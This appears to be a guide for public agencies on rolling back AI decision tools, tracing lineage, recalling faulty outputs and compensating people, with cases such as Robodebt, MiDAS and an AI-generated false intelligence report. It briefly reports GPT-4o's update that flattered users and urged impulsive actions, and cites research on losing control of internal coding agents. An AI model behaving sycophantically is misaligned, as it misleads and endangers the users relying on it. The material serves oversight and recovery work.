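| Every three months | One team loses the tool for half a day without warning | Minutes until the first claim is decided, and claims decided per hour | Rewrite the instructions on the banner and repeat within a month |
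| Twice a year | The whole office works without the tool for a day | Claims decided, against the planned 1,500 | Shorten the time limit and arrange extra staff |
| Once a year | One team works without the tool for a week | Backlog and error rate for each day, and any use of unofficial chatbots | Improve the simple backup tool, then repeat with another team |
| After a change in benefit rules | Each caseworker decides five claims under the new rules before the tool scores any | Errors in applying the new rules | Keep the tool off for those claims until staff can check it |

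## Returning the system to an earlier version

While caseworkers decide claims from the file, engineers have to find out what went wrong and choose which version of the tool to run next. The obvious choice is the version that worked last week, but the agency can restore it only if someone saved all of it.

### What to save

A change to any part of a decision-support system can change its outputs. The agency should therefore save all the parts as one set with one version number, and include that number in the lineage record of every output. The faults in the table are invented examples.

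| Part | What to save | A fault that remains if the rollback omits this part |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model file or the supplier's exact version name, with its settings | A new model ignores the second page of long letters |
| Prompts | Every instruction and example that the model receives | A request for short summaries makes the model leave out its doubts |
| Retrieval index | The documents, the index, and the software that built it | Summaries rely on withdrawn guidance |
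| Reference data | Lookup tables, such as employer codes | One employer's code points to another firm |
| Code | The tool, the gate and every software library they use | The import program counts pay twice |
| Thresholds | Every limit that the gate applies | The gate judges the old model by limits set for the new one |
| Access rules | Who and what may read or change each part | The debt team's export still includes withheld scores |
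| Policy parameters | Benefit rates and income limits, with their start dates | The tool applies the wrong income limit |

The retrieval index is a searchable store of documents from which the system picks passages for a language model to read. It is easy to forget because people rarely think of it as software. Suppose an agency installs a new language model and rebuilds the index on the same night. The rebuild brings back a withdrawn page of guidance that treats a one-off bonus as regular monthly pay. The next morning, a summary wrongly reports that a claimant's income has risen permanently.

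The engineers suspect the new model and restore the old one. The summary is still wrong, because the old model uses the same withdrawn page. The engineers then run the claim through each combination of model and index.

| | Index from before the rebuild | Rebuilt index |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Correct | Wrong |
| New model | Correct | Wrong |

With the rebuilt index, the summary is wrong whichever model writes it. Restoring the whole set would have removed the fault before anyone knew the cause. The agency would still need the comparison afterwards, because otherwise the next rebuild could bring the page back.

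### Two controls for keeping and restoring versions

US agencies can base rollback on a control in NIST's SP 800-53, CM-2(3), retention of previous configurations. It requires an organisation to keep earlier versions of its baseline configuration so that it can roll back, and the organisation chooses how many. NIST's explanatory text mentions hardware, software, configuration files and documentation, but not prompts or retrieval indexes, so an agency should name those itself.

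The number of previous versions to keep depends on how long a fault can go unnoticed. If the invented agency updates its tool every week and may take ten weeks to notice a fault, it needs 11 previous versions: ten that contain the fault and the one before them. If it kept only three, all of them would be faulty. Engineers can find the first faulty version quickly by testing the middle one, discarding the half that cannot contain the change that caused the fault, and repeating. With 11 previous versions, this takes at most four tests if the oldest version is sound and the fault, once introduced, never disappeared in a later version.

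CP-10(2), transaction recovery, applies to systems that process transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes together or not at all, such as saving a score with its lineage record. If the power fails halfway, the database uses a journal of its changes to complete or undo the group. Database engineers call the undoing a rollback, but it undoes only interrupted transactions, so it doesn't correct a wrong score saved in a completed transaction.

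The journal also helps engineers restore the tool without losing claimants' records. If they restored the invented agency's whole server from a midnight copy four hours into the working day, they would erase up to 1,000 scores and whatever caseworkers had decided about them. Engineers should restore only the earlier configuration and leave the case records current. The wrong scores should stay in those records, marked with the version that produced them, because staff will need to find them in a recall.

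### From a disputed output to a decision

When someone questions the system's outputs, the agency can work through four steps.

1. Suspend the affected function, or the whole tool if nobody knows how far the fault extends.
2. Preserve the evidence before anyone restores anything.
3. Try to reproduce the disputed output.
4. Choose between rolling back, repairing the current version and staying on the fallback process.

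Suspension comes first because the other steps take time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examines how an AI company could lose control of coding agents that it uses internally, and finds that delay can make an otherwise valid intervention ineffective. In a benefits agency, for example, even a perfect rollback does not help people who received letters before it happened.

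The evidence includes the claim data as the tool received them, the full prompt, the passages retrieved from the index, the original output, the version number and the gate's log. A hurried engineer can destroy much of this evidence by overwriting the faulty version with the old one.

Engineers reproduce the output by running the preserved inputs through the same saved set on a test copy. A conventional scoring model should return exactly the same score. If it doesn't, the saved set is probably incomplete, and the agency should find out what is missing before relying on any set for a rollback.

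Language models are less repeatable. They usually choose each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Switching off the randomness helps, but small differences can remain because computers round numbers as they add them. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). On shared machines, the order of addition can depend on how many other requests are running. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

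One correct rerun does not show that the system is free of faults. If a fault appears in 20 per cent of runs, ten reruns would all miss it about 11 per cent of the time, and 14 reruns about 4 per cent. Even if nobody can reproduce the fault, the preserved output proves what the caseworker saw.

Rolling back suits a fault that began with a recent change. It is usually the fastest option, and the agency already knows how the old version behaves. But the agency also loses every improvement made since, including any repairs to other faults.

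Repairing the current version makes sense when engineers know the cause and the correction is small, such as removing one page from the index. It is also the only way to resume service if no earlier version is usable. But it produces a version that engineers wrote in a hurry and nobody has used before.

The fallback process is the right choice while the cause is unknown or no version passes its tests. The agency also uses it while preparing a rollback or a repair. If testing an old version took one day and writing and testing a repair took four, the invented agency would have 500 claims in the queue after a rollback and 2,000 after a repair. Both are well below the 7,500 at which claimants would wait too long, so the agency would have time to choose the safer option.

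### When the last good version no longer works

The last version the agency approved may have a fault that the pre-launch tests missed. Even a version that was good can become unusable within a couple of months.

An earlier version may no longer be correct, most obviously because the law has changed. Suppose benefit rates rise in April and the agency discovers a fault in May. If it returns to the March version, the system will apply the old rates to every claim. Storing rates separately from the code, each with its start date, reduces this problem because engineers can combine the March code with the current rates. That combination is still a new version and needs testing like any other, even though its parts are familiar.

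The old version may also be incompatible with newer data. Suppose an update replaces a single income field with separate fields for wages and self-employment. The single field will be empty on new claims, so the old version may treat the income as zero. Engineers can avoid this by filling both the old and new fields until the agency no longer needs the old version. Retrieval indexes have a similar problem. Many represent each passage as a list of numbers produced by a particular model, and numbers from different models are not comparable, so engineers have to roll back the index and the model that built it together.

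The old version may also contain a security flaw that a later update fixed. Engineers can run it on an isolated test copy to reproduce an output, but they should not reconnect it to claimants' files without applying the fix.

### Checking the way back before an update

An agency can find some of these obstacles before it installs an update. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose treating each new version of a robot's skill as a candidate that has to pass four compatibility checks:

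- **Interface:** the rest of the system can still call the new version and use its results.
- **Policy:** the existing rules cover everything that the new version can do.
- **Behaviour:** its success rate, timing, retries and rule violations in test runs stay within expectations.
- **Recovery:** if the new version fails, the system can detect the failure, stop safely and restore the old version.

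The recovery check is more unusual than the others. The paper illustrates it with a new gripping skill that succeeds more often but omits an alignment check. Every grip stays within the safety limits, but the rollback procedure depends on the omitted check. A benefits agency's equivalent would be an update that improves the scores but stops filling in the old income field, which rollback needs.

The paper's process has seven stages. The system registers the candidate, applies the four checks, and tests it in isolation. It then runs the candidate alongside the current version without letting it control anything, a step called shadow deployment. If the candidate passes, the system activates it, monitors it, and rolls it back if its behaviour drifts. The system keeps a record throughout the process.

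The researchers tested the process on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of upgrades, repeated 15 times. These are the averages for the final round.

| Approach | Tasks completed | Unsafe activations |
|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% |
| Install every new version immediately | 72.9% | 60% |
| Staged process | 67.4% | 0% |

The safety result is clearer than the benefit of upgrading. On these averages, staging kept about a quarter of the improvement from installing everything (1.9 of 7.4 percentage points), although Qin and colleagues claim it preserves most of it. The results varied so much between runs that the difference in completed tasks between the two methods could be due to chance. An agency should still expect to miss some good updates if it uses staging.

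The four checks blocked 18 of 24 deliberately faulty versions and none of the 18 sound ones. This result probably overstates how well the checks work, because the researchers designed the faults to violate at least one of them. Loosening the checks' thresholds by 10 per cent halved the share of faulty versions they caught. Shadow deployment revealed 40 per cent of the problems found before activation, and the isolated tests had missed all of those.

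Rollback succeeded in 79.6 per cent of attempts in a simulator that can restore an earlier state instantly, which no real robot can do. Without the recovery check, the figure would have fallen to 58.3 per cent, although the researchers calculated this from existing logs and did not rerun the experiment.

The paper warns that a rollback path that exists in principle may still fail in use because of corrupted data, mismatched software, a trigger that fires too late or the loss of the conditions for stopping safely. A written rollback plan would not reveal these problems, so the agency should rehearse each rollback on a test copy before installing the update. Engineers install the new version, let it process a day's worth of test claims, restore the old version, and check that it can still read the records and reproduce stored scores. They include the day of processing because the old version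 may fail only after the new one has written data that the old one cannot read. The rehearsal also shows how long a rollback takes.

### When a supplier controls the model

Many agencies use hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers. The agency can save its own prompts, index and thresholds, but it can save only the model's name, not the model itself. Two cases show what can happen to the model behind that name.

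On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI installed an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the formal test results had looked good and a small group of users had liked the update. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

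By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. An agency with a fallback process could do better by suspending the tool, because another 24 hours in service would produce another 2,000 scores at the invented agency's rate.

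OpenAI restored the earlier version for free users before paying users (The Decoder, 2025), so two versions were in use at once. An agency could not have told from the date alone which version had produced an output. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and that its release notes lacked detail, so a customer who noticed the change could have spent days looking for a fault in its own prompts.

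The cause would have been hard for a customer to find in any case. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. Engineers who swap one part at a time can miss a fault like this, and testing every combination of old and new versions of the eight parts in the table above would take 256 runs.

A supplier can also lose permission to offer a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the US export-control order of June 2026. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the models' release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw them, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. That is far too short for an agency to choose and test a replacement, even if the supplier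 passed on the news immediately. Anthropic's other models kept working.

Anthropic's announcements do not mention any public body that lost a service. Few can have built anything on Fable 5 in three days, so the episode shows little about what would happen if agencies lost a model they had relied on for years.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but it behaved somewhat differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks certain cybersecurity requests but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When a request is blocked, the service tells the user and sends the request to another model, Opus 4.8. A benefits summary is unlikely to trigger a cybersecurity filter, but a public body that uses Fable 5 to review software could receive answers from two models under one product name. That body would have to test the returned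 model as a new version.

Anthropic could suspend access to its models again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a "fragile truce". In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. An agency with foreign staff or contractors may need to know who could lose access under a similar order.

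These cases suggest several contract terms. The periods are illustrative.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to | What the term cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Keep a named version unchanged until an agreed date, including its filters | Keep a model available after a government bars it |
| Return period | Keep the previous version available for 90 days after each change | Help with a fault that takes longer to notice |
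| Notice | Give 90 days' notice of planned changes, with a list of them, and report emergency changes at once | Give more warning than the supplier receives |
| Identification | Label every response with the exact model and version that produced it | Prevent the supplier from substituting a model in an emergency |
| Export | Let the agency download its prompts, logs, index and test cases at any time in an open format | Provide the model itself, which suppliers of hosted models rarely hand over |

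The agency should use the export term regularly, since the supplier may not keep the data for long. Anthropic said it required customer data to be kept for 30 days with Fable 5 so that it could investigate misuse. If a fault took ten weeks to notice, data from when it began would be well outside that period.

No contract can supply a replacement at 90 minutes' notice, so the agency needs a second complete set built on a different model. This set needs its own prompts and thresholds, because the same confidence figure may mean different things when it comes from different models. In June 2026 another Anthropic model would have been enough, but a model from a different supplier would also cover a failure of the whole company. An open-weight model, which the agency can download and store, is the only kind that nobody else can change or switch off remotely. It may perform less well, and the agency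 has to pay for the computers to run it.

### Letting the system issue outputs again

An old version needs the same tests as a new one, because the claims and the surrounding software may have changed since it last ran. The first test is to replay stored cases. The hypothetical agency could use every disputed claim and 300 randomly chosen closed claims with known answers, including some decided under the current benefit rates. If a fault appears in none of the 300, its true rate is probably below about 1 per cent (3/*n* for a random sample of *n* cases).

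The next step is parallel running, the agency's version of shadow deployment. The tool scores live claims, but the gate shows the scores only to reviewers while caseworkers decide from the file. Two days of this would give the hypothetical agency about 3,000 decisions to compare with the scores, but would add 1,000 claims to the queue. Reviewers need to examine each disagreement because the caseworker, rather than the tool, may be wrong.

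The gate can then release scores for a small share of live work. If the agency chose 200 of the day's 2,000 claims at random, its reviewers would have time to check them all. If a fault made 1 per cent of scores wrong, the sample would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one wrong score on the first day and a 98 per cent chance over two days. Like the random audits, the sample could still miss a fault confined to a few claims, so the agency should add claims of the kind that caused the suspension.

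Anthropic restored access to its models in a similar way. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, days before Fable 5 returned for users worldwide.

A named person has to approve the return. Carlucci and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of leading AI companies, along with the laws that apply to them, and found a role with authority to expand a system's use but none with authority to reduce it. The companies may have someone with that authority without disclosing it. An agency can avoid this doubt by publishing the names of the people who hold each authority. In the invented agency, the head of service and the second approver both sign before the first live scores and again before full service.

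Besides the version and the test results, the signed record should give the cause of the fault and the number of errors that would stop the tool again. If nobody has found the cause, it should be recorded as unknown. The fault may lie outside the saved set, for example in an employer's payroll feed, and the old version may seem to work only because the feed is correct that week. In that case the head of service could keep the extra checks for another month. The approval covers only the set the agency tested, so if an engineer later edits a prompt, the tool needs new tests and a new signature.

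## Correcting outputs and decisions already relied on

In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and its finding about the cargo came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

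An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest, according to Hindustan Times. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as formatted like any other. Commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had produced its contents and called off the operation.

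The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes this account to four anonymous sources, only two of whom described the armed personnel preparing to board. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

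If the account is right, the analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo, but readers of the formatted report did not. A label on the sentence about the cargo, carried over automatically when the analyst reformatted the text, would have shown them. A label alone may not help for long, though. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months, so a note such as "prepared with AI" could soon appear on most reports. A link from the sentence to the manifest entry or intercept behind it would have helped more, because an officer could have checked the evidence before any aircraft took off.

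People planning an operation already had the false report, so restoring an earlier version of the chatbot would not have stopped the boarding. Cancelling the operation did not withdraw the report, which had circulated across the US military. An analyst who found a copy months later could cite it in good faith.

### A warning that did not reach its readers

In a similar case before the Iraq war, which involved no AI, a discredited claim stayed in use. The WMD Commission, which the US President appointed to find out why intelligence on Iraq's weapons had been wrong, traced how this happened.

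In February 2002 the Pentagon's human intelligence service, Defense HUMINT, questioned a man associated with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. He claimed that Iraq had decided to build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged that he was making it up, and in May Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice but did not recall its original report. Analysts began using the claim again in July, and it contributed to the official estimate of Iraq's weapons that October and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. The WMD Commission found that information from a known fabricator also appeared in the President's Daily Brief months after the notice about him.

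The computer system did not link the notice to the report. An analyst who found the report had to remember the notice and realise that both concerned the same man, which was not always obvious from the report. A Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check Powell's speech. He raised no objection and later said he had not known the claim came from that source.

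The intelligence agencies also had no electronic record of which sources each finished paper or briefing was based on, so even a proper recall of the report would not have shown which papers to correct. By the time the Commission reported, Defense HUMINT had started reissuing bad reports with the notice attached. This warns anyone who later reads the report, but not someone who has read only a paper based on it.

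A better recall of the false report would probably not have changed the overall judgement about Iraq. The Commission called the effect of sources linked to the exile group "negligible", since the claims about mobile laboratories came mainly from another fabricator, codenamed Curveball. But the false report had seemed to corroborate him.

Analysts investigating in Iraq concluded by the end of October 2003 that Curveball had invented his story, but the CIA did not formally recall his reporting until May 2004. Its inspector general found that senior managers were afraid to disavow him in case he turned out to be right. An agency can reduce this fear by using two markings, "under review" and "withdrawn". Staff can apply the first on a suspicion and remove it if the suspicion proves wrong.

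### What a lineage record has to link

The two links missing in the Iraq case are part of a longer chain. In the hypothetical benefits agency, staff need to trace a bad figure from the employer's return to the letter a claimant received, and from the letter back to the return when she complains.

| Link | What the record holds | What staff can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output | The records and fields behind each score, with their dates | Every score that used a faulty field |
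| Version to output | The version number of the full saved set | Every score from a faulty update |
| Output to recipient | Who opened the score or received it in an export, and when | Everyone who needs a warning |
| Output to document | The reference numbers of scores or summaries quoted in notes, letters and reports | Documents that repeat the error |
| Output or document to decision | What the official had open when recording the decision | Decisions that someone may need to reopen |

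Software has to create these links automatically, because busy caseworkers will not record them by hand. The last link is the least certain, because it shows that a caseworker had the score on the screen but does not prove that the score influenced the decision. It is a reason to check the decision but should not count as a finding that the decision was wrong.

The agency should keep the record for as long as someone could challenge a decision, and longer if it may have to review older decisions. It must also limit who can search the record, because the record shows which claims each staff member opened and contains personal data about claimants.

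### Recall, step by step

Suppose an update makes the hypothetical tool misread one income field, and 15 working days pass before anyone finds the fault. The tool produces 2,000 scores a day, so 30,000 scores may be wrong. The agency suspends the tool and takes eight steps.

1. Fix the time window. It starts with the last score known to be correct, which here means the day of the update. If the first complaint came on the ninth day and staff started there, they would miss 16,000 scores. The window ends when the last copy leaves users' screens, which may be later than the system stop.
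2. Find the affected outputs. Staff search the lineage record for every score that used the faulty field. If they are unsure which fields the fault touched, they should include too many scores and narrow the list later.
3. Mark them. Each score stays on file as evidence, with "withdrawn", the reason and the date beside it wherever it appears. At the same time, the agency pauses letters, debts and collections on every affected claim.
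4. Notify every recipient. Each caseworker gets a list of their own claims and has to acknowledge it. Debt collectors and other agencies need the same warning, by telephone if they may be about to act.
5. Find derived documents. Staff search for anything that quotes an affected score, then for anything that quotes those documents, and continue until a search finds nothing new.
6. Reopen decisions. A different caseworker decides each claim again from corrected records, without seeing the old score. Decisions to leave a claim alone count as well, because a false all-clear lets an overpayment grow.
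7. Repair the harm. The agency cancels wrong demands, returns money and deals with whatever followed from them.
8. Confirm completion. Every affected score needs a final status, and someone who did not run the recall checks that none is missing.

Besides letters and notes, the fifth step covers records such as a monthly report to ministers, which may include the wrong scores in its totals. The tool's own checks may also rely on wrong data. In the invented agency, one check compares a claimant's income with last month's. If a doubled figure stays in the records, next month's correct figure will look as if the income has suddenly halved, and the gate will withhold a good score. If engineers later train a new model on past scores and decisions, they must leave out the withdrawn ones.

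Copied text without a reference number is harder to trace. Staff can search for distinctive phrases or amounts, but they will not find a figure that someone has rounded or read out at a meeting. Staff should therefore send the warning to anyone who might have passed the information on, and ask whether they did.

When staff set the period to review, they may also need to include cases from before the system started. MiDAS, an automated system that Michigan used to detect unemployment insurance fraud, began deciding cases in October 2013. But it looked back six years, so its findings covered claims from as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

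### How much work lineage saves

In the invented agency, lineage shows that 3,600 of the 30,000 suspect scores (12 per cent) used the faulty field. Of these, 40 per cent informed a decision. Caseworkers had not yet acted on the rest, or had decided the claims without opening the scores. Reopening the 1,440 affected decisions takes 1,080 hours, at 45 minutes each. Without lineage, staff would have to examine all 30,000 files, which would take 22,500 hours.

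In general, if *N* outputs are suspect, a share *a* used the faulty data, a share *b* of those informed a decision, and each review takes *h* hours, the total is

*N* × *a* × *b* × *h*.

An agency that cannot identify the affected outputs has to treat *a* as 1, and one that cannot link outputs to decisions has to treat *b* as 1. The table is based on the assumptions that 40 per cent of scores informed a decision, with the same rate for scores that used the faulty field and those that did not, and that the reviewers who normally handle withheld scores spend all of their combined 180 hours a day on the recall.

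| What the agency can trace | Files to review | Hours | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30,000 | 22,500 | 125 |
| Decisions only | 12,000 | 9,000 | 50 |
| Inputs only | 3,600 | 2,700 | 15 |
| Inputs and decisions | 1,440 | 1,080 | 6 |

On these figures, tracing inputs saves more than tracing decisions, because the faulty field affected only about one in eight scores. If a fault affected every score, tracing decisions would save more. An agency can't know in advance which kind of fault it will have, so it needs to be able to trace both inputs and decisions.

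Six days is still a long time for someone who has received a false demand, so the reviewers should start with decisions that led to a demand for money rather than work in date order. If there were 200 of these among the 1,440 decisions, reviewing them would take 150 hours of staff time, and the reviewers could finish them on the first day.

These savings depend on the lineage record being complete. Engineers can test it by running all 30,000 claims through the repaired tool and comparing the new scores with the originals. If a claim's score changes but the claim is not among the 3,600, the record has a gap. An unchanged score does not show that a claim was unaffected, because the written summary beside it may have contained the wrong income and misled the caseworker.

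Reviewers should also check a random sample of the 26,400 scores that the search ruled out. If the search wrongly ruled out 2 per cent of them, a sample of 150 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those errors. Checking the sample takes about 112 hours, which adds a tenth to the recall's workload. Even if the reviewers found no errors, several hundred could remain, so the agency should still let claimants report mistakes after it closes the recall.

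### Robodebt

The largest official repairs of this kind involve automated systems that followed fairly simple rules. None of the three cases described here involved modern AI, but they show how long repairs take when an agency must make them for hundreds of thousands of people.

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared benefit claims with tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office recorded annual income, so the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights. For example, someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly reported no income. Before Robodebt, officials had used averaging only as a last resort and had investigated about 20,000 high-risk files a year by hand.

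The Robodebt scheme raised debts from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Services Australia's *Information about Robodebt* (2023). It had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, but continued for almost three more years. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

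The government stopped the scheme with one announcement on 19 November 2019, but did not promise refunds until 29 May 2020, after a court had declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. Manthorpe (2021), in *Services Australia’s Income Compliance Program*, examined the refunds as Commonwealth Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government agencies. He found that Services Australia, which ran the scheme, should have recorded on each debt whether it relied on averaging. Without this link from input to output, staff had to go through the debts manually.

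Manthorpe also criticised Services Australia for setting out to identify the debts that relied on averaging before freezing them. He thought it should have frozen every debt in the programme immediately, restarted each one only after confirming it was valid, and written to everyone affected at once. This would have delayed the collection of some valid debts, but nobody would have kept paying a false one while officials searched the files.

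Freezing a debt did not stop all of its effects. Manthorpe found that Services Australia should have done more to prevent frozen debts from blocking people's requests for advance payments. It had also been slow to find people with private repayment arrangements, who needed to know that they could pause their repayments.

The New Daily (2020) reported that the government would refund more than A$720 million, including interest and recovery fees, to 373,000 people, starting on 1 July 2020. Services Australia reduced unpaid debts to zero. The debts it refunded or cancelled totalled A$1.76 billion, according to The Independent.

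The total cost is usually given as A$2.4 billion, but nearly three-quarters of that is the false debts themselves, which the government had no right to collect. About a quarter is compensation for the harm, made up of A$112 million paid in 2022 and A$475 million that the Federal Court approved in June 2026. Payments for individually assessed claims will not start until mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*), 13 years after the first robodebts.

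Payments cannot repair the worst harm from the robodebt scheme. The inquiry linked at least three suicides to it, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. At the 2026 hearing, the judge thanked two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving robodebt notices.

### Michigan and Medicaid

MiDAS decided unemployment fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later admitted nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions and that it had added large fines automatically. The state then seized pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General (2022).

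The often-quoted 93 per cent error rate for MiDAS applies to findings that no human reviewed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that staff had reversed about 47.5 per cent of the cases they had reviewed that year. The two rates probably describe different groups of cases. The review was still unfinished in May 2017, almost two years after the automatic findings stopped.

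The agency announced US$20.8 million in refunds. Democrats in the state legislature pointed out that refunds would not make up for foreclosures and bankruptcies, though their statement, reported by Michigan Building Trades, did not include a count of the families affected. The Attorney General also acknowledged that the later US$20 million settlement "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced" (*State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency*). A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended.

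A repair in 2023 went much faster. States run Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, under CMS's rules. They had kept almost everyone enrolled during the pandemic and could start removing people again in April 2023. Software was supposed to renew each person automatically if existing records showed they still qualified, but in some states it assessed the household as a whole. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so a child could lose coverage because a parent did not qualify and the family had not returned a form.

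At the end of August, CMS told states to look for this fault, pause the terminations it caused and restore people's coverage. Three weeks later it announced that 30 states, including the District of Columbia, had the fault and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain coverage. The coverage figure came from the states' preliminary estimates and is weaker evidence than a count of people whose coverage has been restored.

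| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Medicaid renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | 4 years and 4 months | 22 months | About 5 months after removals resumed |
| People affected | About 450,000 | More than 40,000, on the agency's first estimate | Nearly 500,000 |
| What people got back | A$1.76 billion in refunded or cancelled debts, and A$587 million in compensation paid or approved | US$20.8 million in announced refunds and a US$20 million settlement | Health coverage |
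| What nobody could undo | Deaths, and years of distress | Lost homes and bankruptcies | Treatment that people missed while uninsured |

The Medicaid fault was easier to correct in some ways than Australia's unlawful debts. One regulator could describe the fault precisely and order every state to check for it, and restoring coverage did not require anyone to work out what each family had lost. The fault also did not call the whole programme into question, whereas officials in Australia had a reason to delay because they would have had to admit that their method of raising debts was unlawful. Even so, the comparison supports acting for everyone affected by a known fault, without waiting for each person to prove they were affected.

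### When a decision cannot be reversed

A compensating action makes up for harm that remains after a reversal. The term comes from databases, where engineers cannot undo a completed payment that others have relied on, so they make a second payment in the opposite direction. The accounts then balance, but both payments, and whatever happened between them, remain in the record.

The invented benefits agency could plan its compensating actions before it needs them. These are illustrative.

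| What has already happened | What the agency can reverse | What remains | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant has received a false demand | The demand | Worry, and hours spent finding payslips | A written apology and a fixed payment |
| She has paid it | The payment, with interest and fees | Late charges on bills she could not pay | Payment of those charges |
| A landlord has refused her because of the debt | The entry on her record | The lost tenancy | A letter to the landlord and help with housing costs |
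| The tool has missed an overpayment | Further overpayment, from today | A debt that grew because of the agency's mistake | Cancelling the part that built up after the fault began |

Reopening decisions, as in the last row, can harm the people it is meant to help, because caseworkers will find some claimants who owe more than anyone had noticed. Manthorpe raised a related problem in Australia, where Services Australia could refund a debt and later claim it again with better evidence. He recommended that the agency tell people this early and explain how they could challenge a new debt. If an agency doesn't warn people, they may spend their refund and then receive another demand.

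Some outputs lead to actions whose harm can hardly be compensated. If the boarding in 2026 had gone ahead and someone had died, correcting the intelligence report would have helped only its later readers. When a system informs irreversible actions, the agency should put more resources into checks before release and fewer into plans for recall. It could, for instance, require an officer to open the source evidence before giving the order.

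### Who has to come forward

An agency can correct every case in its records or wait for people to apply. Waiting is cheaper, partly because many people never apply.

In Michigan, the agency first estimated that the automatic findings had affected more than 40,000 people. The state's Supreme Court then limited the lawsuit to people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, so people who had been just as falsely accused got nothing from the settlement if the state had first taken their money earlier. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, that left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 (39 per cent) filed a claim. Each claimant would receive more than the state had seized from them.

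Similarly, in Australia, about 125,000 of the roughly 450,000 people affected registered for a share of the A$475 million in compensation, as The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports. Services Australia had sent notices by post, email and text message, but late registration closed on 15 May 2026, more than five weeks before the court approved the settlement, so anyone who first heard of it from news of the approval was too late to register.

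Some people had challenged their robodebts years earlier at a tribunal, which upheld the debts using averaged income. In April 2021 they were still waiting for a solution while others received automatic refunds, and Manthorpe urged Services Australia to find a way to repay them.

Suppose 400 of the invented agency's 1,440 reopened decisions were wrong. If the agency had waited for claims and people had come forward at Michigan's rate, it would have corrected 156 and left 244 in place. The real rate could be higher or lower, because applying for compensation from a lawsuit is different from asking an office to fix a mistake. But a claimant who does not know that her letter was based on a faulty score has no reason to ask for a correction.

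Requiring people to apply for compensation is easiest to justify when the agency cannot see their losses. It can tell from its records that someone paid a false debt, but not that she borrowed from a relative to do it. Asking for proof limits false claims, but it can also mean that very few people are compensated. HMRC, for example, had compensated 51 people by April 2026.

The Robodebt settlement offers people a choice between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The lawyers running it expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, more than a year before the first individually assessed payments. The invented agency could go further and send a fixed payment to everyone whose decision it reverses, without requiring an application. Anyone who lost more could then claim the difference. The agency would still need current addresses and bank details. In September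 2023, more than three years after the Robodebt refunds began, Services Australia was still asking some former customers to update their details so that it could pay them.
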